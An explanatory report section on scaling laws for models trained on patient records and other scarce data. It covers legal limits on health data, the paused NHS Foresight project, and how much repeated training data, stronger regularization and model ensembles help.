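### Records from another country

Sun and colleagues' dataset contained about 9.5 billion tokens from the records of 5.8 million patients, more than 3 million in Taiwan's national health insurance database and 2 million in several US states. The two countries use different codes, so the researchers converted Taiwan's to international ones. They used official conversion tables where they could. For the remaining codes, about 4,700, they asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find the closest match and kept the matches it rated medium or high confidence. The conversion reduced Taiwan's 85,000 drug codes to fewer than 3,600.

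They then trained a model with 160 million parameters on three mixtures, each of about 6 billion tokens, and fine-tuned it to predict 11 cancers and heart and blood vessel diseases in US patients:

| Training data before fine-tuning | Average AUROC on US patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| 6 billion unique Taiwanese tokens | 0.898 |
| 100 million US tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 |
| 100 million US tokens repeated 30 times, plus 3 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.912 |

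Sun and colleagues stress the last row, where the mixture did slightly better than US records alone. But the two rows above it show that the small US collection produced nearly twice the gain over no pretraining that the Taiwanese collection did, even though the Taiwanese collection had 60 times as many unique tokens. A curve that counts all patient records equally would therefore be misleading. The relevant amount of data seems closer to the number of records from similar patients and a similar health system, with foreign records as a useful supplement.

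The advantage of US records could be larger or smaller on other tasks. Fine-tuning on many labelled US patients probably made up for some of what the Taiwanese records lacked, and the whole range, from no pretraining to the best mixture, is only 0.028.

### Why the compute exponents differ

Three of the studies fitted power laws for the best way to spend compute. The best model size grows as C^a and the best number of training tokens as C^b, where C is compute. Since compute is roughly proportional to size times tokens, a and b should add up to about 1:

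| Data | a (model size) | b (tokens) | With ten times the compute | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (Chinchilla) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times the size, 3.2 times the tokens | about 20 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.58 | 0.44 | 3.8 times the size, 2.8 times the tokens | about 1,000 |
| Epic Cosmos | 0.52 | 0.51 | 3.3 times the size, 3.3 times the tokens | about 1,000 |
| Taiwan and US | 0.34 | 0.69 | 2.2 times the size, 4.9 times the tokens | 4 to 14 at the lower budgets |

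For about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the recommended model size was 119 million parameters according to Epic's fit and one billion according to Sun and colleagues, although both were modelling sequences of medical codes.

The researchers who used MIMIC-IV gave two possible reasons why their exponents differed from those for text. Medical events might be a different kind of sequence, or the dataset might have been too small to give reliable exponents. Comet's results favour the second explanation. Epic's team made tokens in a similar way, used the same IsoFLOP method on 500 times as much data, and got almost the same exponents as for text.

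The high ratio of tokens to parameters appeared in both studies, so it probably stems mainly from the records or how they were split into tokens. One plausible reason is that many of these tokens are easy to predict. Only a limited number of endings make sense after "E11", and a chronic diagnosis often repeats an earlier one. A small model might learn most of the patterns in such tokens, leaving more compute for additional data.

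Sun and colleagues instead gave every code its own token, for a vocabulary of 225,568. This makes each prediction harder and the model's size difficult to define. They give the size of their smallest recommended model as 160 million parameters, but by the dimensions they list, its output layer alone has about 173 million, so the stated size must leave out most of the vocabulary. That layer accounts for roughly two thirds of the computation in this model, but only a little over a third in the billion-parameter model.

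The exponent a changes considerably depending on which parameters are counted. Estimated from only the smallest and largest recommended models, it would be about 0.42 without any of the parameters tied to the vocabulary and about 0.26 with all of them. Differences in parameter counting also helped explain why the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws disagree.

Their learning rate may also have mattered. It was 0.00001 for models with fewer than a billion parameters, while RAVEN's was 0.00022 for a model of 144 million. If the rate was too low, the models would have learned little from each token, and small models would have been affected most because they usually do best with higher rates. That could make large models trained on few tokens look like a better choice than they are. This is a guess, since the researchers reported no comparison of learning rates, but Porian and colleagues found this sort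 of error in the older work on web text.

The studies also differ in how often they repeat data. In the Taiwan and US study, the recommended model for 2 × 10¹⁹ operations processed 5.6 billion tokens, less than one pass over the data. Many MIMIC-IV runs must have gone over their records dozens of times. A model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, which is a reason to use compute on a larger model, but a larger model also overfits sooner. It is hard to predict which effect would dominate.

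None of these exponents measures how loss falls as data grows, as Chinchilla's β does. An a of 0.52 describes how much larger to make a model when compute grows, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how much lower its loss would be with twice as many patients. The best support for the premise from coded records is therefore indirect. It consists of smooth IsoFLOP curves in three datasets and better predictions from more patients in one.

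### Heart traces

Researchers have measured the effect of more data over a much wider range with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as wavy lines rather than language. Earlier comparisons gave confusing results. In one, a model with 3.8 million parameters matched or beat models more than 20 times its size.

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, suspected that such comparisons changed the network design, training method and size at once. They trained over 120 models, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on about a thousand to a few million recordings from CODE, which covers 1.6 million patients. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results, using recordings in place of tokens. The formula explained more than 95 percent of the variation in loss on new recordings from CODE, which is stronger evidence of a regular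 curve than any of the studies of coded records provides.

The result depended on how the models were trained. Some learned to predict six diagnoses that experts had attached to each recording. On new recordings from CODE, these models were limited mainly by the amount of data, and making them larger helped little. Others used self-supervised training, which needs no diagnoses, and learned to fill in missing heartbeats or to recognise when two segments came from the same recording. These models kept improving with more data and more parameters.

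Li and colleagues also tested the models on other ECG collections, after training a simple classifier on top of each one. In these tests, self-supervised training was up to 16 times more data-efficient, as measured by the scaling exponent. This means that its curve was up to 16 times steeper, not that the models needed a sixteenth of the recordings. The ratio can be that large when the other method's exponent is close to zero. The result is encouraging for a hospital with many ECGs but few expert labels, because its existing recordings may be more useful than the lack of labels would suggest.

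## Why real records are hard to use for training

Epic's team trained on the records of 118 million patients. The researchers at NYU Langone had 1.29 million and could not get enough additional records to plot how performance changes with more data. Both teams worked in the United States under the same federal privacy law, so the difference lay mostly in who held the records and on what terms. The argument's second premise is that developers can use only a small part of a field's records. This evidence suggests that how far the premise holds depends a good deal on the developer.

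### Four kinds of scarcity

"Data scarcity" in medicine can mean at least four things, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

Some events are so rare that even a full set of national records contains few examples. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 57 patients in England. Pooling several countries' records would help, but looser data-sharing rules within one country would not. Records of rare cases also tend to be harder to share, because members of a small group are easier to identify. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) uses patient data from one specialised Swiss rehabilitation centre. Other researchers who want the data must send a proposal to the corresponding author, get approval from the centre's data-governance board, and sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone or pass the data on.

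Other records are plentiful but inaccessible. *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings* describes an extreme case in which a healthcare provider's outside software supplier forbids access to the underlying database. The provider has nothing to train on, even though its doctors write notes all day.

Records can also be open but unlabelled. The lack of labels doesn't matter for next-token prediction, but it does for fine-tuning and testing. In the Chilean waiting-list data from the same study, every referral already names a medical specialty, so the researchers had 3.4 million training examples for predicting it. They had 7,987 for marking diseases, drugs and other clinical terms in the text, because an annotator has to label those.

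Later notes can sometimes supply the labels. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) took 702 admissions from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, and cut each record at a random moment before discharge. A language model read the notes from before the cut and wrote questions such as whether the patient would need dialysis. It then answered them using the notes from after the cut, which produced 6,900 labelled examples. Fine-tuning on 6,400 of them raised an open model's AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799, about the same as GPT-5's 0.795. No doctor assigned the labels, so some may be wrong. The method also works only for outcomes that somebody later wrote down, so if every doctor missed a diagnosis, the model would learn to miss it too.

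Finally, records may cover only some people or places. Taiwan's insurance database, which Sun and colleagues used, covers over 99 percent of the population and more than two decades of care. That is a lot of data for predicting disease in Taiwan, but it helped a model of American patients less than a far smaller set of American records did.

### The stock of public web text

Public web text is running short for a different reason, which is that models have grown large enough to use most of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the stock of human-written public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and useful repetition. The range of uncertainty runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to train on datasets about as large as the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. (Such forecasts move around.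 In 2022, researchers at the same group, Epoch AI, expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.)

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 5 percent of that stock. Comet was trained on 136 billion, about 0.05 percent, although the two kinds of token are not really comparable. The estimate leaves out private text, so hospital notes are not part of the stock that is running out.

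All large developers draw on much the same web pages, and getting permission to use more data wouldn't create more pages. Hospitals, by contrast, produce more medical records every day, but most developers can't access them. A shortage of web text therefore gives developers a reason to want clinical records, but doesn't make those records easier to access.

### De-identification in the United States

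The main American rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. Once a hospital has de-identified its records by one of two permitted methods, the rule no longer restricts what anyone does with them.

The first method, called expert determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and to document the analysis. The expert must consider what the recipient could learn by combining the records with other available information.

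Under the second route, called safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs and most geographic detail below the level of a state. It can keep only the year of dates connected with a patient, such as birth, admission and discharge. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information.

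The date rule makes it harder for models to learn from the order and timing of events, because a year alone can't show that an infection followed surgery by three days. In MIMIC, all of a patient's dates are instead shifted by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals between them.

Names are harder to remove from free text, because they can turn up anywhere in a note. If a hospital has a million notes with five names in each, software that finds 99 percent of the names still misses 50,000. This may be one reason the large studies of patient records have used codes and left the notes out.

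HIPAA also permits some uses of identifiable records. Patients can authorise a use, and a review board can waive the need for their authorisation in research. A hospital can also share a "limited data set", which keeps dates and some location details, with a recipient who signs an agreement. American law therefore permits quite a lot of training on patient records. But it does not require hospitals to share anything for research, and many have little reason to.

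### Health data in Europe

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category and prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision of care, and scientific research with legal safeguards. A developer also needs one of the legal grounds required for processing any personal data.

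Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous, and so exempt, only if nobody could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The regulation does not list identifiers whose removal is enough to meet this test. Replacing a name with a code makes data pseudonymous, and the hospital that holds the key must still treat them as personal. They may not be personal data for a recipient without the key, since the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data do not always count as personal data for everyone who holds them.

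A newer law, the European Health Data Space regulation, goes further than HIPAA or the GDPR by requiring holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes. It came into force in March 2025. Its rules on secondary use, meaning use beyond the patient's own care, apply to most kinds of data from 26 March 2029 and to some others, including genetic data, from 26 March 2031.

The approved purposes explicitly include training and testing algorithms. A developer will apply to a national access body for a permit and then work inside a secure computing environment. It can download only non-personal data from that environment. Patients can opt out. Uses such as advertising and setting insurance premiums are forbidden.

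By the end of the decade, a European start-up could have a legal way to access records it cannot get now. It is less clear whether the start-up could take away a model trained on them, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The access bodies will have to decide when a model's parameters count as non-personal data.

### Access terms

Contracts and institutions add further restrictions. MIMIC is among the most open sources of detailed hospital data. Anyone can apply for it through the website PhysioNet, but applicants must complete a course on research ethics and agree not to identify patients or share the data. Turtel and colleagues confirmed that model providers met these terms before using them to process the notes, and illustrated their method with an invented patient. PhysioNet also asks researchers to share models trained on such data under the same agreement as the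 data. A company therefore can't simply add MIMIC to a general chatbot's training data.

Access to records may still be restricted even when people have consented to their use. Participants in All of Us, a large American research programme, agree to broad research use of their data, but researchers may not export individual records. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) therefore used a version of Qwen with 9 billion parameters, which could run inside the programme's own computing environment with the memory available there.

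Access to records can also be temporary. For *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers had access to the records of 2,125,549 patients in the north-west of England from 8 June to 8 November 2025. They worked on a secure system with two H100 processors.

At 40 percent of their peak speed, two such processors could perform about 10²² operations in five months, enough to train a compute-optimal model of 9 billion parameters on 190 billion tokens. If these patients had as many coded tokens each as Epic's patients, their records would supply fewer than 3 billion tokens. The supply of records and the permission to use them, which covered one study, would have limited the training of such a model.

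Cosmos, the collection of medical records behind *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, is open only to health systems that contribute to it, all of which are Epic customers. By joining, an academic hospital that uses Epic's software can get access to hundreds of times more records than it holds itself. A start-up with no patients has no records to contribute, so it can't get access, however good its model or privacy protection.

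### Foresight

England should be a good place to train models on patient records because one public health service, the NHS, treats nearly everyone. National data also include more people from minority groups and more people with rare diseases than smaller datasets do. Researchers at University College London and King's College London tried this with a model called Foresight. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, they used de-identified records of about 57 million people from November 2018 to December 2023. They aimed to help clinicians and planners predict health outcomes following the COVID-19 pandemic.

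The researchers explicitly bet on scaling. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a slide presentation by one of them, describes the recipe as big data, expertise and big compute, and cites Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws. The model had 243 million parameters and trained in four days on eight graphics processors. The researchers planned to compare its predictions for about 1,500 diseases, in the month after a COVID-19 infection and over all of 2023, with those of a simple statistical model that ignores the order of events.

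Even a whole country's records contained little data per person. Ellershaw reports about 8 billion events and NHS England reports over 10 billion, or roughly 140 to 175 per person. Comet's data had about 1,280 tokens per patient, partly because Epic splits one event into several tokens and excludes people who rarely see a doctor. Still, the researchers using the national records called their data "broad but shallow" in NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, and hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans.

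During the pandemic, NHS England collected coded records from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold most of a patient's history, but researchers could use them only for work related to COVID-19. UK LLC's *NHS England dataset restrictions* (2025) lists this condition in the terms for another group of researchers.

On 29 May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England. It recommended pausing the Foresight project and asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. David Wrigley of the BMA said doctors had not known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research was being used to train Foresight (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The Royal College of General Practitioners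 (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project. In its defence, it told Digital Health News that a professional advisory group of GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement, that only approved researchers worked on the data inside its secure environment, and that staff checked any results before they were taken out.

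Both sides had a point. A model of the pandemic's indirect effects has to cover many diseases, because COVID-19 disrupted care for most of them. But a model that can estimate the risk of 1,500 diseases is a general tool, whatever its builders intend. Permission to use health data is usually limited to a stated purpose, but pretraining is useful largely because the model can later be used for purposes nobody specified in advance. Similar projects are likely to face the same conflict.

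The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to a passage quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, by the time the work paused they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, made predictions and calculated some performance measures. They had not yet asked to take these results out of the secure environment, so the preprint contains none.

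medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project's public claims of success therefore had no checked results behind them. As a criticism of the publicity this seems fair. NHS England still describes Foresight as demonstrating "significant potential benefits". But unpublished results are not evidence that the model predicts badly. They mean that the largest English experiment of this kind has so far told outsiders nothing about how much better a model gets with 57 million patients than with 1.5 million, the number behind its predecessor.

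The regulator's conclusions are hard to establish. According to medConfidential, the ICO accepted that NHS England, not the research institute involved, was legally responsible for the data. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it, according to its log entry, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The project was still on hold when medConfidential wrote about the preprint.

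The rules have since loosened a little. In February 2026 the health secretary directed NHS England to share the pandemic GP records for wider research, according to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026). NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) limits this to approved studies and certain participants, such as those who have explicitly consented. This suits studies with volunteers but doesn't obviously help with training a model that requires everyone's records.

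### Reasons for keeping records closed

These restrictions have a purpose, because removing names does not make a long medical history anonymous. Foresight's records span about 1,900 days, which gives over a billion possible combinations of three dates, roughly 20 for each person in the data. Someone with access to the records who knew the dates of three of a neighbour's hospital visits could often pick out the neighbour's record, if the dates were exact. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, said the richness that makes such data valuable for AI also makes them very hard to anonymise. Rocher advised keeping the models under strict NHS control.

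Consent is also difficult to honour. ZME Science reported that Foresight's training data excluded the GP records of people who had declined to share them, but that their opt-out did not cover data on hospital visits or vaccinations. According to the same report, the researchers could not remove a person's record from the model after training.

Trust is another difficulty, because it is easy to lose for reasons unrelated to a particular model. In July 2026 NHS England apologised for an official document that had misdescribed which suppliers could see patient data. Stan (2026) reported in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* that staff of Palantir, an American data company, could view identifiable records in part of a new NHS platform. By September a health minister was blaming mistrust of Palantir for roughly 60,000 additional opt-outs from data sharing in four months,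 according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*.

Sixty thousand people are about 0.1 percent of those in Foresight's data, far too few to noticeably change the model's loss. But the doctors' email stopped work on all 57 million records. For a developer, the bigger risk is losing the confidence of the institutions that control access. And if patients begin to tell their doctors less, the records will become less useful for both care and training.

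### England's single patient record

Each GP practice in England legally controls its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The government's Health Bill, introduced in May 2026, would create a single patient record combining GP, hospital, mental health and social care information. The health department would probably become the controller, but the BMA wants GPs to keep control of their part, according to Digital Health News' *BMA calls for GPs to control single patient record data*.

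The single patient record was still a proposal on 1 December 2026, when PoliticsHome's opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it* called for the bill to include patient rights and open standards.

Foresight's researchers wanted a deeper record than the one they used, and a joined-up record would provide it. But the plan is mainly meant to give patients and clinicians a complete view, and a record built for care does not automatically become training data. In May, the BMA (2026) complained that its GP committee had taken no part in discussions about who would have access or for what purposes.

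### Legal files and bank records

Law has much more public text than medicine. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project has put about 6.7 million American court decisions online, totaling roughly 40 million pages. At 500 tokens a page, that would be 20 billion tokens, enough to train a compute-optimal model with one billion parameters in one pass.

Public legal text leaves out most of a lawyer's daily work, since advice, negotiations, draft contracts and settlements rarely appear in published judgments. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer generally needs a client's informed consent to reveal information about the client's case, and disclosure can also weaken the client's right to keep that information out of court. A law firm with decades of such files may therefore be unable to pool them with a competitor's. Legal training data is scarce mainly because these files are closed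 and the public text covers legal work unevenly.

In finance, a single company can have more data than all the medical studies combined. Visa processed about 234 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year, compared with 136 billion tokens in Comet's training set. The payments company Stripe announced in 2025 that it had trained a model on tens of billions of its transactions. Financial records are also not a special category of data under the GDPR, though ordinary privacy law and banking confidentiality still apply.

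Fraud makes up a tiny share of payments, so rare events are a problem here too. But cardholders supply labels in the normal course of business when they dispute charges. Outside researchers have access to almost none of this data and must rely on company accounts and other public filings.

### Scarcity depends on who is training

Real records are hard to get for a general AI company or a university group without a hospital. These developers can get MIMIC and a few similar collections, but the terms make it hard to release a model trained on them freely. Epic, Taiwan's health authorities and large card networks don't have the same problem getting permission, because they already hold the records or control access to them.

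Developers who have access to medical records may still not have enough of them. Epic's largest model was trained on about 12 passes over its data. In the Comet experiments, the best ratio was about 1,000 training tokens per parameter. That ratio may not apply to Foresight's data, but if it does, one pass over Foresight's 8 billion events would suit a model of about 8 million parameters, and Foresight had 243 million. Even the best-placed developers in medicine would therefore have to reuse their records many times to train the models they want.

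## What repeating the same data adds

Researchers already train models on the same patient records more than once. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) made five passes over one set of records, which came to between 197 million and 479 million tokens depending on how the events were split. How much scarce data limits such models depends on how much they learn from tokens they have already seen.

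### Counting repeats as a fraction of fresh data

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published the best-known early study of repeated data, training models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. For the same compute, four passes over a dataset gave almost the same loss as one pass over fresh text four times the size of that dataset. Further passes helped less and less.

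To describe this, they kept Chinchilla's formula but replaced the number of tokens processed with a smaller number, the effective data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the idea in a form equivalent to this, where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

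The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to their own training runs and got an R* of about 7.8. At that value, four passes over the data are worth as much as one pass over 3.5 times as much unique data. Sixteen passes are worth 7.6 times as much, and even unlimited passes are worth only 8.8 times as much.

This ceiling affects forecasts of when text will run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues drew a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from the 2023 work. They settled on 5 times because reaching the top of that range would take far more passes than developers normally make.

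### When repetition does harm

Real models get worse when data is repeated too many times. The formula doesn't predict this, because effective data can never fall, which implies that another pass does no harm. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. Test loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes, then rose even as training loss kept falling. The rise can be steep. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text did best after about five passes, and by the 32nd pass their loss was 2.7 to 2.8 nats higher.

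The 2023 team knew about this. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the team left most of the overfitted runs out of its fit.

Lovelace and colleagues put them back in. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They fitted Chinchilla's formula to the single-pass runs, used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were new, and looked at how far the real loss was above the prediction. The gap grew with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrank with the amount of unique data. Their simplest law adds it as a penalty:

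L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

A repeated token therefore helps the model learn, as a fresh token would, but also adds to overfitting. With P = 0.023, this law explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for effective data. A longer version with four fitted constants explained over 99 percent. In that version the penalty grows as (R − 1)^1.68, so each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

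The new law also implies that extra compute is better spent on a larger model and fewer passes, whereas the 2023 study recommended a smaller model and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the older study's use of Chinchilla constants fitted to another group's training runs. Even for single-pass runs, with no repeated data, those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the older study's losses. With refitted constants, the older formula also favoured larger models.

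They then tested the advice with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Under the effective-data law, the best choice was 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.34. Under their own law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 17.73, or about 0.09 nats less loss. This is better evidence than a close fit, because neither model was among the runs used to fit the law.

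### The value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats without relying on a fitted formula for it. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on web pages. Each model processed between 5 and 300 tokens per parameter, in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes. For every size they also measured the curve for fresh data, so they could look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. They call that amount U_eq and define the value of a repeated token as:

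η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. A value of 1 means repeats were as good as new text, and 0 means they added nothing.

For example, a model of about 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. This unit divides the loss by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Reaching the same loss without repetition would have taken 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass therefore lowered the loss as much as about 21.2 billion fresh tokens would have, so η is 21.2/25, or about 0.85. The estimate is rough because the loss curve is so flat here that a change of 0.002 in the loss could move η as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

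Across the main experiment, a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh data. Later passes depended on how much training each parameter got. With eight passes, the average repeat was worth about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but nothing, or less than nothing, at 5. Chai and Xiong define the critical number of passes, R_c, as the point where the average repeat is worth half a fresh token:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

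That is about four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten passes at 300. Model size made hardly any difference at the same number of tokens per parameter.

They also compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss followed one quantity:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N / U

So z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Apart from the exponent, this is the penalty Lovelace and colleagues had found.

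The heaviest repetition left models worse off than training on the same data once. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with a single pass over the same unique tokens, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss than the single pass, in one case by 3.21 bits per byte. No effective-data formula can describe these 21 runs. In such a formula, repeated data can count for zero but never less, so the predicted loss is never higher than the loss after one pass.

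### An example with 267 million tokens

MIMIC-IV gave its researchers about 267 million training tokens, and their larger models stopped improving. Suppose that a developer has the same number of unique tokens and a model with 100 million parameters. The third column below uses Chai and Xiong's formula, and the last uses the longer law from Lovelace and colleagues:

| Passes | z | Extra loss compared with fresh data (bits per byte) | Predicted test loss (nats per token) |
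|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.94 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.023 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 2.62 | 0.057 | 3.24 |
| 16 | 5.62 | 0.129 | 3.19 |

Loss is about 0.02 bits per byte higher after four passes over the same records than after one pass over four times as many. With sixteen passes, the gap is about 0.13. Since the developer doesn't have more records, the useful comparison is with stopping earlier. Going from one pass to four lowers the predicted loss by more than half a nat. Going from eight to sixteen lowers it by only 0.05 nats and doubles the compute. The predicted loss is lowest at about 15 passes.

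The two laws differ on how fast the value of repeated data fades. In this example, the average repeat falls to half the value of a fresh token at about five passes under Chai and Xiong's formula and at about sixteen under the other law. Different training methods probably explain much of the difference, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a standard protection against overfitting, while Lovelace and colleagues used the usual amount.

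All these constants come from web text, and they vary even there. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their simplest law to the 2023 runs, the penalty P was one eighth of its value in their own runs. Bits per byte has no clear meaning for coded patient records, because a diagnosis token isn't a piece of text. The general pattern may carry over to hospital data, with early passes doing little harm and later ones adding a penalty that grows with model size and shrinks with more unique data, but the numbers in the table are only illustrations.

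### Why studies disagree about larger models

Some researchers report that larger models tolerate fewer repeats, and others find little difference or the opposite. Chai and Xiong reproduced all of these results by changing what they held fixed as the model grew:

| Held fixed | What happens to z as the model grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | Rises with model size | Loss was lowest after 15.3 passes with 127 million parameters and after 3.6 with 2 billion |
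| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | Falls slightly | Loss was lowest after about four passes at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| 20 processed tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset repeated eight times | Falls slightly | Repetition cost 0.032 bits per byte with 45 million parameters and 0.022 with 1.2 billion |

(The slight fall comes from the embedding table, which makes up a smaller share of a larger model.)

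A company that trains on web text can collect more of it for a larger model, so the lower rows may apply to it. A hospital has a fixed number of patients, so a larger model means fewer unique tokens per parameter, and repeating the data stops helping sooner.

The best model size is still unclear. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Yet the best model in Lovelace and colleagues' test had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three passes. Chai and Xiong's main experiment stopped at 361 million parameters, and they acknowledge that much larger models with very little training per parameter might do better. The safest course for a hospital is to try a few sizes and choose the number of passes separately for each.

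The order of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before repeating it, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition also raised loss sooner on predictable text. After 16 passes over 200 million unique tokens, a small model's loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while its loss on books had not risen. Billing codes and templated notes are fairly predictable, which is a reason to expect loss on them to rise early, as it did on code.

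### Stronger regularization

Regularization is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting random details of its training examples. The most common form is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter then stays large only if the data repeatedly push it away from zero, so the model is less able to memorise details that appear only once.

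Kim and colleagues asked how well a language model could perform when trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tuned the number of passes over the data and the model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay as well, and found that the larger models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With that change, loss fell steadily as model size increased.

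They express the gain as data efficiency, which is how many times as much data the ordinary method would need to do as well. The largest model they trained this way had a data efficiency of 2.09. By extrapolation, an infinitely large one would reach 2.29.

In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent but raised the loss after a single pass over the data. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger weight decay gave better results only above a training budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At three times that budget, its perplexity was much lower, at 20.34 compared with 23.13 for the usual amount.

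A hundred passes over the same data were still too many in Kim and colleagues' tuned runs. The best number was 16 for their smaller models and 8 for their larger ones.

### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got a larger gain from ensembles. They trained several models separately on the same text, each with a different random start and order of examples, and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had a data efficiency of 3.75. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size:

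| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Estimated best loss (nats) | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tuned | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Yang and colleagues explain why averaging helps, using a simplified mathematical model in place of a language model. Part of each model's error is its own, because of its random start, and part is common to all models that learned from the same examples. With E models, the error of the average is:

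ensemble error = shared error + (error of one model − shared error) / E

Averaging four models removes three quarters of the individual part. In the simplified model, only the individual part keeps growing when training goes on too long, so the models in an ensemble can also be trained for more passes. But averaging more models doesn't remove the shared part, which comes partly from the limited data. If a rare drug reaction is missing from the records, for example, none of the models will learn about it.

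In experiments with real language models, averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, with the same compute.

Training the five-model ensemble takes roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations if each member makes 16 passes over the data, which the two processors in the NHS medication study could do in about two days. Running five models for every patient would be a bigger obstacle, but a single model can retain most of an ensemble's benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed this with the original data and trained one small model on the mixture. That model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain.

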